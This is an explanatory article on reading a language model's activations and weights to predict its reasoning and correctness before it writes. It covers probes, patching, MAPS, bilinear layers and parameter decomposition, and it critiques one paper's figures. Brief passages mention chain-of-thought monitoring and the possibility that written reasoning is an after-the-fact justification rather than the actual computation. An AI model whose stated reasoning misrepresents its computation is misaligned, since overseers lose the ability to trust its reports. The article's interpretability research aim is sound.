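# Predicting a language model's reasoning from its internal states before it generates text

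## What exists inside a model before its first word

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It builds an answer one piece at a time, repeating the calculation for each piece. Before the first piece appears, the network has processed the entire question, producing millions of numbers. Some researchers read those numbers, or the fixed parameters that produce them, to try to predict what the model will do. Their work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

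### From the question to the first output token

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) built thousands of small problems like "b = 2 + 3, a = 4 + b, what is a?" The obvious way to get the answer, 9, is to first work out that b = 5, which the question doesn't state. The researchers used this format because it let them control the number of steps in a problem and the order of the equations.

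The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The problem above comes to roughly 20 tokens. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers that represents it. The list has 4,096 numbers in the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and 16,384 in the one with 405 billion.

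The lookup table is part of the model's weights, the numbers set during training, which stay the same for every question. Activations are the values the model calculates from those weights and a particular input. Changing the 3 in the problem to a 4 changes the activations from that token onward but leaves the weights the same.

The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 32 in the smaller Llama model and 126 in the larger. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions: at every position it forms a query, compares it with a key from each position it can see, and copies more content from the positions that match better. The feed-forward part, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position on its own. Both parts add their result to the vector they read and leave the rest in place. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for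 Transformer Circuits*, named this running total the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell})$$

where $h_{\ell}$ is the residual stream after that layer. The stream at any depth is therefore the original token vectors plus everything that the layers so far have added. Once a layer has written something there, it persists unless a later layer actively deletes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out.

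In the example, attention at the token "3" can fetch the "2" and the plus sign, and a feed-forward part can then write some pattern that stands for 5. At the "b" in "4 + b", attention can fetch that pattern from the earlier line. At the last token of the question, a later layer can combine it with the 4 and write a pattern for 9. After the final layer, the model multiplies the last position's vector by one more table of weights, which gives a score for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores to probabilities. If "9" has the highest probability and the model picks the likeliest token, its first word is 9. One such trip through all the layers is a forward pass. (Some designs send the vectors through the same layers several times. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, discusses rumours that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is one of them.)

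A model doesn't have to take that route, though. It could add 4 and 2 to get 6, then add 3 to get 9, without ever computing 5. It could also have seen so many similar sums in training that it goes almost directly from the pattern of digits to the answer. All of these routes produce the same output token.

### Where the state sits

The pre-generation state is the set of activations at all prompt positions after the model has read the question and before it produces the first output token. For a 20-token prompt in the smaller Llama model, the residual stream alone contains 20 × 32 × 4,096 numbers, or about 2.6 million. Many studies read only one vector of 4,096 numbers, taken from the last position in a chosen layer. This position is a good choice because the model produces the first output token from it, and it can draw on information from every earlier position.

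The last prompt position holds only part of the state. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that attention heads read the current position and all preceding ones. This stays true once the model begins to write. When it produces its tenth output token, attention can read the "3" or the "b" in the question directly, without the information first passing through the last prompt position. If a researcher doesn't find the 5 at the last position, it may be stored a few tokens earlier, where attention from later tokens can still reach it. Some models restrict this access. In the 24-layer model that *TokEval* (2026) describes, three of every four layers attend only to a window about a quarter as long as the full context, and the fourth attends to all of it.

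Each position in the prompt also attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the activations at "3" are identical whether the question goes on to ask for a or for b. Any work the model does specifically to answer "what is a?" has to happen at those words or after them. The order of the equations matters for the same reason. If "a = 4 + b" came first, the activations at its "b" could not yet encode the value 5, because the line that defines b would come later.

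### Reasoning that the model writes out

After picking a token, the model appends it to the text and runs again on the result. This lets it store intermediate results in what it writes. It can write "b = 5", read that back, and then compute 4 + 5. Reasoning steps that a model writes out before its answer are called a chain of thought. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares them to jotting down the working of a hard maths problem, which a model needs to do because it can compute only a limited amount in a single step.

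*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known way of getting a model to write out its reasoning. Earlier researchers had trained models to produce intermediate steps, but this method requires no training. It puts a few worked examples before the question, eight for most of the paper's arithmetic tests. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the sample answer explains that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. When the examples gave only final answers, a model answered that a cafeteria had 27 apples left. With the steps included in the examples, it wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, which is the correct answer.

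On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models of the time. It helped only at around 100 billion parameters and above; smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps. In two control experiments, the model either wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning or gave its reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as no reasoning at all, so the gain depended on meaningful text written before the answer. Kojima and colleagues then showed that adding the single sentence "Let's think step by step" also helps on many problems (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

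Current reasoning models need no such prompt, because training has taught them to write this kind of text. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model. The model attempted problems, and simple rules rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the expected format. Models were still writing out their reasoning in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra listed chains of thought among the things the company monitors. However, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better base models get better at reasoning without written steps.

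Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought an "interpretable window" into a model's behaviour, but added that fully characterising the computation behind an answer remained an open question. They checked 50 cases in which one model had reached the right answer and found that the written steps were sound in all but two. This shows that the mathematics was usually valid, but leaves open whether the model's activations followed the same steps. A model might have a pre-committed answer, meaning one fixed before it writes its reasoning, in which case a line such as "b = 5" would be a justification produced afterwards.

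### Three things to predict

A forecast made from the pre-generation state can have three different targets.

The easiest property to define is whether the model's answer will be right. A predictor can do well at this without any information about what the answer is. Ten-step problems are harder than two-step problems with small numbers, so the length of the question alone helps predict whether the model will get it right. Researchers therefore need a text-only baseline, a predictor that uses the words or length of the question but none of the activations. If this baseline does as well as a predictor that uses activations, then the activations haven't improved the prediction.

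A second target is the answer the model will give, which may differ from the correct one. In the example, the correct answer is 9, and if the model almost never fails, anyone who solves the problem can guess that it will write 9 without reading its activations. The informative cases are those in which the model is about to write 8 and the predictor, reading its activations, predicts 8.

The last thing to predict is whether the model's steps go through 5, through 6, or through neither. This prediction is much harder to score because the output does not reveal the steps, and a correct forecast of success or of the answer is compatible with all three routes.

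### Probes, steering and patching

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses that the language model and the probe are trained separately. The language model is trained once and then only supplies vectors, which the probe learns to map to labels. A linear probe, the usual kind, computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation vector and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. The probe learns the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$. To look for the sub-answer in the example, a researcher would collect activations from thousands of similar problems, label each with its correct sub-answer, and test the probe on sums it has not seen. Kudo and colleagues train a separate probe for each combination of token position, layer and variable, which shows where and when each value becomes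 available. A probe can also succeed by memorising, so some studies train a second probe on shuffled labels and report how much better the original does.

AUROC, which some papers write as AUC, is the chance that a probe gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a probe scores five problems for how likely the model is to solve them. The model solves three, with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and fails two, with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of a solved and a failed problem, the solved one has the higher score in five (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The measure is useful when one outcome is much more common than the other. If a model solves 95 problems in 100, a predictor that always outputs "right" is 95% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives every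 problem the same score and ties count as half.

Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations during a run to see whether behaviour changes. The vector is often the average activation over one group of inputs minus the average over another. In the example, the groups could be problems in which b is 5 and problems in which b is 3. The researcher then runs a problem with b = 3 and replaces $h$ at some layer with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the difference between the averages and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the answer moves from 7 towards 9, the vector has some influence on the answer. Barez and colleagues caution that the added vector may shift several features at once, or affect behaviour through a pathway that has little to do with the supposed mechanism.

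Activation patching swaps in real activations from another run. It takes two prompts and three forward passes (*PatchLens*, 2026). The source prompt could be "b = 2 + 1, a = 4 + b, what is a?", with the answer 7, and the target prompt the original one, with the answer 9. The third pass runs the target prompt, but replaces the activation at one layer and position with its counterpart from the source run. If the output moves towards 7, that activation carries information that differs between the two problems. The kind of information depends on the pair of prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example "The Colosseum is in". Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" finds where the model handles the landmark, while swapping in activations from the Italian version of the sentence finds where it stores the language.

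Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient for the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can disagree. If a model stores the value 5 in two places and can use either, overwriting one copy does not change the behaviour, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the copy plays no part.

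### Readable, used and computed

Three claims about the 5 in the example are easy to confuse.

When a model is given 2 + 3, the 5 is readable if a probe can decode it from the model's activations. This doesn't show that the model computed the 5, because the activations also contain the 2 and the 3, and even a linear probe can add them. Suppose the activation vector holds the two digits as quantities x and y, and the probe gives each candidate sum k the score 2k(x + y) − k². For 2 and 3, the candidates 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24, so the probe outputs 5 even if the model never added the digits. The model also may not use a value that a probe can read. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the model's task. A failed probe doesn't prove that the value is absent, since the model may encode it in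 a form that the probe cannot decode.

The model uses the sub-answer 5 if changing it changes the output. Researchers can test this with steering or patching, where changing the 5 to a 3 should change the answer from 9 to 7. But patching the activation at the input token "3" before the first layer, where the vector represents only the input digit, would give the same result. Replacing that digit with a "1" changes the question, and so changes the answer. An effect on the output therefore does not establish that the patched activation held a sub-answer.

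When a model is given a longer sum that includes 2 + 3, it computes the 5 if it derives it from the 2 and the 3 rather than carrying both digits forward until a late layer adds everything at once. If the model never writes the 5 down, the 5 is an unwritten intermediate value. To show that a model computed such a value, a researcher needs evidence that an activation tracks the sum rather than the separate digits, and that the next step uses the sum from that activation. A researcher can present such an account as a feature circuit, a graph of which inputs and internal features increase the activity of which others on the way to one output.

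A successful prediction in any of these experiments may identify the computation that produces the answer, or only something that correlates with it. A probe could predict the 9 on every problem of this kind without showing whether the model ever represented a 5. Barez and colleagues suggest treating probe results as hypotheses to test with steering or patching.

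## Searching the weights for reasoning routes

A model's weights exist before anyone asks it a question, so they are the earliest place to look for the steps it will take. If training has produced a route that answers "b = 2 + 3, a = 4 + b, what is a?" by first working out that b is 5, that route must be encoded in the weights, because they are all that training changes. *Weight-of-Thought Reasoning* (Punjwani and Heck, 2025) presents a method that "examines neural network weights before inference to identify reasoning pathways", where inference means running the trained model on a question. The paper's experiments don't identify pathways this way. Other researchers have extracted information from trained weights, though, and their results give a fairly clear idea of how far the approach can go.

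### The six steps of Weight-of-Thought

The method uses a network of "reasoning nodes", each of which holds a vector and exchanges messages with the others. Producing an answer takes six steps.

1. An encoder turns the question $x$ into a vector $x_0$. Separately, a "weight analyzer" Ψ extracts pathway information from the relevant weights: $P = \Psi(W)$. One part of $P$ guides the nodes, another the connections between them, and another the way their results combine.
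2. Each node gets a starting vector, $n_i^{(0)} = \sigma(W_i x_0 \odot P_{\text{node}}^{(i)})$. Here $W_i$ is the node's own weight matrix, ⊙ normally means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, and σ is a nonlinear function.
3. The nodes exchange messages for $R$ rounds. Each pair of nodes gets a score, $\frac{W_{\text{edge}} \cdot [n_i, n_j]}{\sqrt{h}} \cdot P_{\text{edge}}^{(ij)}$, where $\sqrt{h}$ only sets the scale. A further function turns the scores into attention weights $A^{(r)}$. Each node then receives a mixture of the node vectors, $M^{(r)} = A^{(r)}(N^{(r-1)} W_{\text{msg}})$, where $N$ stacks all the vectors, and updates its own.
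4. A weighted sum merges the nodes into one vector, $z = \sum_i a_i n_i^{(R)}$. The weights $a_i$ depend on the node vectors and on $P$.
5. Several layers refine the result, each adding a correction: $r_s = r_{s-1} + f_s(r_{s-1})$, starting from $r_0 = z$.
6. An output layer for the type of task gives the answer, $y = f_{\text{task}}(r_S)$, which is either a class such as "yes" or a number.

Punjwani and Heck report that their network, which has about 2 million parameters by their count, has an accuracy of 0.91 on syllogisms (if all Bloops are Razzies and all Razzies are Lazzies, does it follow that all Bloops are Lazzies?). A chain-of-thought language model with about 175 billion parameters scores 0.88. On geometry questions, the network scores 0.86 and the language model 0.82. For number sequences, algebra problems and counting problems, they report mean squared error, where lower is better.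 The network's error is 0.81 on number sequences, 0.94 on algebra and 1.02 on counting, compared with 1.12, 1.42 and 1.62 for the language model.

### What Ψ reads

The whole claim depends on Ψ, but Punjwani and Heck give no formula or algorithm for it, and no criterion for what counts as a pathway. Their most detailed diagram labels Ψ's inputs as $W_{\text{embed}}$, $W_i$ and $W_{\text{edge}}$, followed by an ellipsis. Of these, $W_i$ and $W_{\text{edge}}$ belong to the reasoning nodes, which Punjwani and Heck created and trained for these tasks.

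The implementation uses GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, as its encoder. It adds eight new nodes, a four-layer transformer, four refinement layers and the output layers on top. Any pathways that Ψ finds among the nodes are therefore in the new network. None of the experiments locates a route inside GPT-2 or any other existing language model. Punjwani and Heck list as a limitation that integrating the idea into very large existing models still presents technical hurdles.

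Regardless of how Ψ works, the formula $P = \Psi(W)$ also has the problem that it doesn't contain the input $x$. Once training ends, $P$ is the same for a syllogism as for a sum, so it can't be used to predict which route a particular question will take. $P$ can then be absorbed into the weights, because multiplying $W_i x_0$ entry by entry by a fixed vector gives the same result as rescaling the rows of $W_i$. This leaves an ordinary network with slightly different weights. The routing that does vary between questions comes from $A^{(r)}$, which depends on the node vectors, and those are activations.

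The appendix includes sample dialogues in which a "Math Node" detects a doubling pattern and a "Logic Node" checks it. The six steps end in a class or a number, and none of them generates text. Punjwani and Heck don't explain how they obtained the dialogues.

### Checking the reported numbers

The figure of 2 million parameters can't include the encoder, which is about sixty times larger. Even the new layers would have to be much narrower than GPT-2's to fit that figure, since a standard four-layer transformer with GPT-2's vector length of 768 has about 28 million parameters. The paper doesn't give their width.

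The regression errors are also inconsistent. The three in the main results average 0.92, but the full model's error is 1.20 in the ablation study, which removes one part of the network at a time. The accuracies are consistent, at about 0.88 in both places. The ablation study contains the only direct evidence that weight guidance helps. Punjwani and Heck report that performance falls by 23% without it, but every accuracy in that study equals 0.880 multiplied by the "relative performance" in the same row, and every error equals 1.20 divided by it.

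| Change to the network | Relative performance *r* | Reported accuracy | 0.880 × *r* | Reported error | 1.20 ÷ *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message passing | 0.85 | 0.748 | 0.748 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| No weight guidance | 0.77 | 0.678 | 0.678 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| One refinement step | 0.90 | 0.792 | 0.792 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| No node specialisation | 0.88 | 0.774 | 0.774 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Linear chain only | 0.72 | 0.634 | 0.634 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

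All ten values match to the last digit. Accuracy and squared error come from different tasks, and removing a component would normally worsen them by different amounts. Punjwani and Heck call the relative performance figures "estimated", so they most likely calculated the other two columns from those estimates. If so, the study contains five estimates and no separate measurements, and it can't show that weight guidance matters.

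The main results would be hard for others to check. The paper lists five types of task and a random 80/10/10 split for training, validation and testing, but it doesn't name the datasets or give their sizes. It labels the large baseline only "CoT (LLM)", with no model name or prompt. The new network was trained on 80% of the problems, but the paper doesn't say whether the baseline was given any of them. A small network trained on a narrow set of tasks can beat a much larger general one without any weight analysis. The worked examples are also odd. On a handshake problem, the baseline's written steps reach the correct answer, 45, but an extra line marked as an error then gives 50.

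Punjwani and Heck published the paper at a workshop on language-model agents in Vienna in July 2025, three months after the preprint. The preprint doesn't link to any code. The ACL Anthology, an archive of language-technology papers, lists no other papers by Punjwani, and nobody appears to have published a replication.

### Reading an attention head without running it

For an existing language model, attention is the easiest part to read from the weights. An attention layer contains several heads, which work side by side. In the formulation of Elhage and colleagues, two matrices describe each head. The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ sets how strongly each position attends to each other position. The output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ sets what the head then adds to the residual stream. If $X$ holds the residual vectors, one row per position, and $d_h$ is the size of the head, then

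$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X W_{QK} X^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad Y = A X W_{OV}$$

where the softmax turns the scores in each row into shares that add up to 1, and $Y$ is the head's output.

*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) introduced MAPS, a method that uses $W_{OV}$ to work out what heads do without running the model. To test whether a head turns countries into capitals, MAPS takes the vector for "France" from the model's token lookup table, $E$, and multiplies it by $W_{OV}$. This gives what the head would write if it attended only to "France". MAPS then multiplies the result by $U$, the table that normally converts the final layer's output into a score for each token. If "Paris" gets one of the highest scores, the head maps France to Paris.

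In a toy model with two-number vectors, let "France" be (1, 0) and "Egypt" be (0, 1), and suppose that $W_{OV}$ swaps the two entries. France becomes (0, 1). If the output table scores "Paris" by the second entry and "Cairo" by the first, Paris gets 1 and Cairo gets 0. Egypt becomes (1, 0), so Cairo gets 1 and Paris gets 0. This country-to-capital operation is visible in the weights without running the model on a prompt.

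Doing this for all tokens at once gives a matrix $M = E\,W_{OV}\,U$, with a score for every pair of an input token and an output token. Elhelo and Geva then take a list $D_R$ of pairs $(s, t)$ that express a relation $R$, and calculate the share for which $t$ is among the $k$ highest scores in the row for $s$:

$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbb{1}\left[t \in \mathrm{top}_k(m_s)\right]$$

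For most relations, $k$ is 10 for the models with smaller vocabularies and 25 for Llama 3.1. The researchers count a head as implementing a relation if its score reaches 15%, a threshold they chose after comparing real heads with randomly initialised ones. This threshold is low, so a head can count as a country-to-capital head even if it misses most capitals.

They tested the method on 20 relations in six models. In one experiment they gave the models prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked whether each head promoted "London". In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores from the weights correlated with the heads' behaviour at 0.71 or more for most relations, and at 0.85 for capitals.

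The more convincing experiment switched off heads. Pythia 12B, an open language model, answered 97% of the capital questions correctly. When Elhelo and Geva switched off up to 150 of the heads with the highest country-to-capital scores, accuracy fell to zero. Switching off the same number of random heads left it at 95%, and switching off the capital heads didn't hurt performance on the control tasks for other relations. The model therefore uses these heads to name capitals. The effect was weaker for plain copying, where accuracy fell only from 100% to 68%. The scores came from the weights alone, but showing that the heads mattered required running the model on actual questions.

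MAPS can also start from a head instead of a relation. It finds the tokens that the head changes most, lists what the head maps them to, and has GPT-4o describe any pattern in the list. GPT-4o found a pattern in 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. One head maps periods of time to longer ones, such as day to month and month to year. Patterns were much rarer in the early layers, possibly because those layers work with information that doesn't correspond to output words.

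MAPS has two gaps that matter for reasoning. It does not use $W_{QK}$, so it cannot show when a head attends to a country. It also covers only operations that map one token to another, so it cannot find the step that adds 2 and 3 to produce 5, because addition takes two inputs.

### Feed-forward layers that multiply

Operations that combine inputs often happen in the feed-forward layers, which are harder to read. A standard feed-forward layer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result and multiplies by a second matrix. Because the function is nonlinear, the effect of a weight in the first matrix depends on what the rest of the input adds to the same entry.

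Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, got round this by changing the architecture. A bilinear layer replaces the nonlinear function with a multiplication, $g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx)$. The amount that it writes in any chosen direction is then $x^{\top} Q x$, where $Q$ is a symmetric matrix that comes straight from the weights. Such a matrix splits exactly into perpendicular directions $v_i$ with strengths $\lambda_i$, its eigenvectors and eigenvalues:

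$$x^{\top} Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i \,(v_i^{\top} x)^2$$

The decomposition is exact, and researchers can keep the few terms with large $\lambda_i$ and drop the rest. Pearce and colleagues tried this on a puzzle about how an image classifier had learned to label digits. The largest term showed that the classifier compared each image with one particular "1" and its negative. They needed only the weights to find this, while earlier researchers had used the dataset and a hint. However, they had to train a bilinear version of the classifier because their method doesn't work on the original.

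They found a small piece of language processing in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One output feature becomes active when a negation such as "not" coincides with signals that favour negative words such as "bad". It then raises the probability of positive words such as "good". Neither input is enough by itself. The matrix for this feature has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66, which is what a multiplication looks like in this form. For two signals $a$ and $b$,

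$$ab = \left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{a-b}{2}\right)^2$$

The two squares cancel if $b$ is zero, and the first is larger if both signals are present. Pearce and colleagues approximated the feature's activation using only those two terms, with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active.

This comes closer than MAPS to showing how a model combines two pieces of information. But Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked the example, and the exact algebra works only for bilinear layers. Even with bilinear layers, the weights alone weren't enough, because someone has to choose which output direction to analyse in a deep model. Pearce and colleagues took theirs from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that learn features from a model's activations on a large set of texts.

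### Splitting trained weights into parts

Parameter decomposition tries to find the operations in an ordinary model without choosing them beforehand. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts of the form $u v^{\top}$. Given an input $x$, such a part measures how far $x$ points along $v$ and writes that amount of $u$. The difficulty is that many different sets of parts add up to the same matrix. For example,

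$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix alone gives no reason to prefer one split over the other. The better description depends on the activations the model produces in practice. If the model's inputs usually point along (1, 1) or (1, −1), for example, the second split describes each input with one part, while the first uses two.

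Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the idea to a whole small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method looks for parts such that only a few matter for any one token. An extra network estimates how important each part is at each token, and training then removes different combinations of the supposedly unimportant parts and penalises any change in the output. Some combinations are random and others are adversarial, chosen by an optimiser that searches for the most damaging removals. Testing different combinations guards against parts that cancel each other out, since removing two such parts together might change nothing even though the output depends on each of them.

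The decomposition had room for 38,912 parts, and the model used about 10,000 of them. On average, only 205 mattered for any one token. Many had a recognisable role. For example, one part responds to "it", and another responds to "and", "or" and "but".

These parts are an imperfect account of the model and leave out a fair amount of what it does. With all of them switched on, its prediction loss was 2.72, almost the same as the original's 2.71, but with only the parts that had any estimated importance for the token, it rose to 2.94. Bushnaq and colleagues calculate that the original model had reached that level after about 12% of its training. The adversarial test also broke the decomposition when the search for damaging removals ran long enough. The divergence from the original output rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of search to 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition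 needn't survive every possible attack.

It's also unclear how well this method scales. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried it on single weight matrices from larger models. They gave a language model four text examples on which a part was active and one from a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20. On a matrix from Qwen-3-8B, the earlier method scored 0.22, and their own method, which ties each part to a feature in the model's activations, scored 0.57. They also tested whether deleting parts from the weights could change chosen features without disturbing the rest. On the same matrix, deletions guided by their method were 6.7 times as well targeted as random ones, while those guided by the earlier method did no better than random.

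Cao and colleagues ran the earlier method themselves, on one matrix at a time, although Bushnaq and colleagues designed it for a whole network. The odd-one-out test also measures whether a part has a recognisable theme, and a part can have one without accurately describing the computation. Still, it matters that adding information from activations made such a difference. Cao and colleagues had expected this because, they argued, the weights alone don't specify which parts correspond to mechanisms the model actually uses.

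### Available and triggered operations

The attention analysis by Bushnaq and colleagues shows exactly where the information in the weights runs out. In their decomposition, the attention score between two positions is a sum over pairs of parts, with one part from the query weights and one from the key weights. Each pair contributes

$$(x_t \cdot v_Q)\;\left(u_Q^{\top} R\, u_K\right)\;(v_K \cdot x_{t'})$$

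Here $x_t$ and $x_{t'}$ are the activations at the two positions, and $R$ depends only on the distance between those positions. The middle factor comes from the weights, so anyone can calculate it before the model sees a question. The outer factors measure how well the current activations match what each part responds to. If either is zero, the pair contributes nothing, however large the middle factor is.

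The outer factors hardly matter for some pairs. The middle factor of one pair in the model's second layer is strongest at short distances, which suggests that the pair directs attention to recent tokens. Its two parts are important on 97% and almost 100% of tokens, so the weights give a good idea of what the pair does on nearly any text. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query part, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply. Another pair detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The weights show that this detector exists, but whether it is active depends on the sentence.

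Reasoning steps are more like the second case. A model's weights might allow several routes to the 9 in the example sum, and the weights would be the same whichever route the model used on a given problem.

Knowing which operation is strongest isn't enough to predict the model's reasoning either. Attention shares add up to 1, so the share one token receives depends on the scores of all the others. A later layer can also suppress what an earlier one wrote. A single head may have several uses. Of the GPT-2 XL heads that Elhelo and Geva could classify, 38% implemented relations from more than one of their four categories (algorithmic, factual, linguistic and translation). For the relation between a word and its last letter, the correlation between weight scores and behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the surrounding text could affect the heads. Elhelo and Geva take such drops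 as a sign that a head may switch operations depending on the context.

A search of the weights could still, in principle, rule out a route by showing that no part of the model can perform one of its steps. None of these methods is complete enough to show that. MAPS would miss an addition step even if the model had one, and the decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues doesn't fully reproduce the model it describes.

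To predict the route for a particular question, a researcher has to run the model on that question and read its activations. The weights and the question together determine every activation up to the first output token, but computing those activations requires running the forward pass at least as far as the layer of interest.

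## Predicting whether the answer will be right

A researcher who knows which questions a model got right can look for a pattern in the activations that separates the successes from the failures. On most kinds of question, this pattern predicts correctness better than guessing, even before the model has written anything. It is harder to establish what the pattern represents. Questions that look hard to anyone are usually hard for the model too, so the pattern may only reflect how hard the question looks.

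### Building a success probe

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use about the simplest recipe there is.

1. Give the model a question and save the residual stream at the last prompt token.
2. Let the model answer, always taking the likeliest token, so that each question has one fixed outcome.
3. Compare the answer with the reference and label the question right or wrong.
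4. Average the saved vectors of the "right" questions, $\mu_{\text{true}}$, and of the "wrong" ones, $\mu_{\text{false}}$. The difference, $w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$, is the "correctness direction".
5. Score each new question by how far its vector $h$ lies along that direction, starting from the midpoint $\mu$ of the two averages:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

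Suppose the vectors had only two entries, and the averages were (3, 1) for right and (1, 1) for wrong. Then $w$ is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A new question with the vector (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, slightly on the "right" side. The second entry doesn't affect the score because it is the same in both averages. The AUROC measures how well these scores rank new questions. Other researchers replace steps 4 and 5 with logistic regression, which is also linear, or with a small neural network.

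Step 3 is easy to get wrong. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found that 60.6% of a model's GSM8K answers were graded correct when its output was limited to 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the grader could read were correct. A probe trained on the labels from the 224-token run would partly learn which solutions run long. Solutions to other problems can also run long, and two of the studies below cut their models off at 512 tokens. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that rough automatic grading can even create a probe signal that survives tests on other data.

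### From trivia to arithmetic

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their direction on TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions, in six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They then tested it on other subjects without retraining. As a text-only baseline, they trained a classifier on vectors that an OpenAI embedding model produced from the questions, using the same right and wrong labels. The ranges below cover the six models.

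| Test questions | AUROC, correctness direction | AUROC, text-only (logistic regression) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On the trivia questions, the text-only classifier predicts better than the direction for five of the six models, and a version that uses decision trees does so for all six. On new subjects, the direction does much better than the text-only classifier, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take as evidence of a "signal of self-competence" that the text alone doesn't contain.

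However, that comparison changes the type of classifier as well as its input. The text-only classifiers are more flexible than a difference of two averages, so they can more easily learn to rely on the topics of the trivia questions, and this alone could make them transfer badly.

The highest and lowest scores are consistent with a direction that tracks how familiar the subject is. For one model, questions about the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein score highest among those it answers correctly. The question about A. A. Milne's birth year also scores high, although the model's answer is off by ten years. Questions to which models reply "I don't know" score near the bottom.

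The direction transfers well to simple arithmetic, but its results on GSM8K are close to guessing, so mathematics in general isn't the obstacle. The arithmetic problems range from "What is 5 plus 2?" to products of three-digit numbers, so predicting correctness on them may only require telling easy problems from hard ones. GSM8K's word problems need several steps, but the prompt asked for the final number straight away, and the models solved only 11% to 44% of them without written reasoning. The GSM8K results are therefore weak evidence about problems that a model works through in writing.

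There may also be no single correctness direction. Directions trained separately on the smaller datasets are mostly close to perpendicular, with cities and notable people as the main exception. A general confidence signal should have produced similar directions.

### Success with written reasoning

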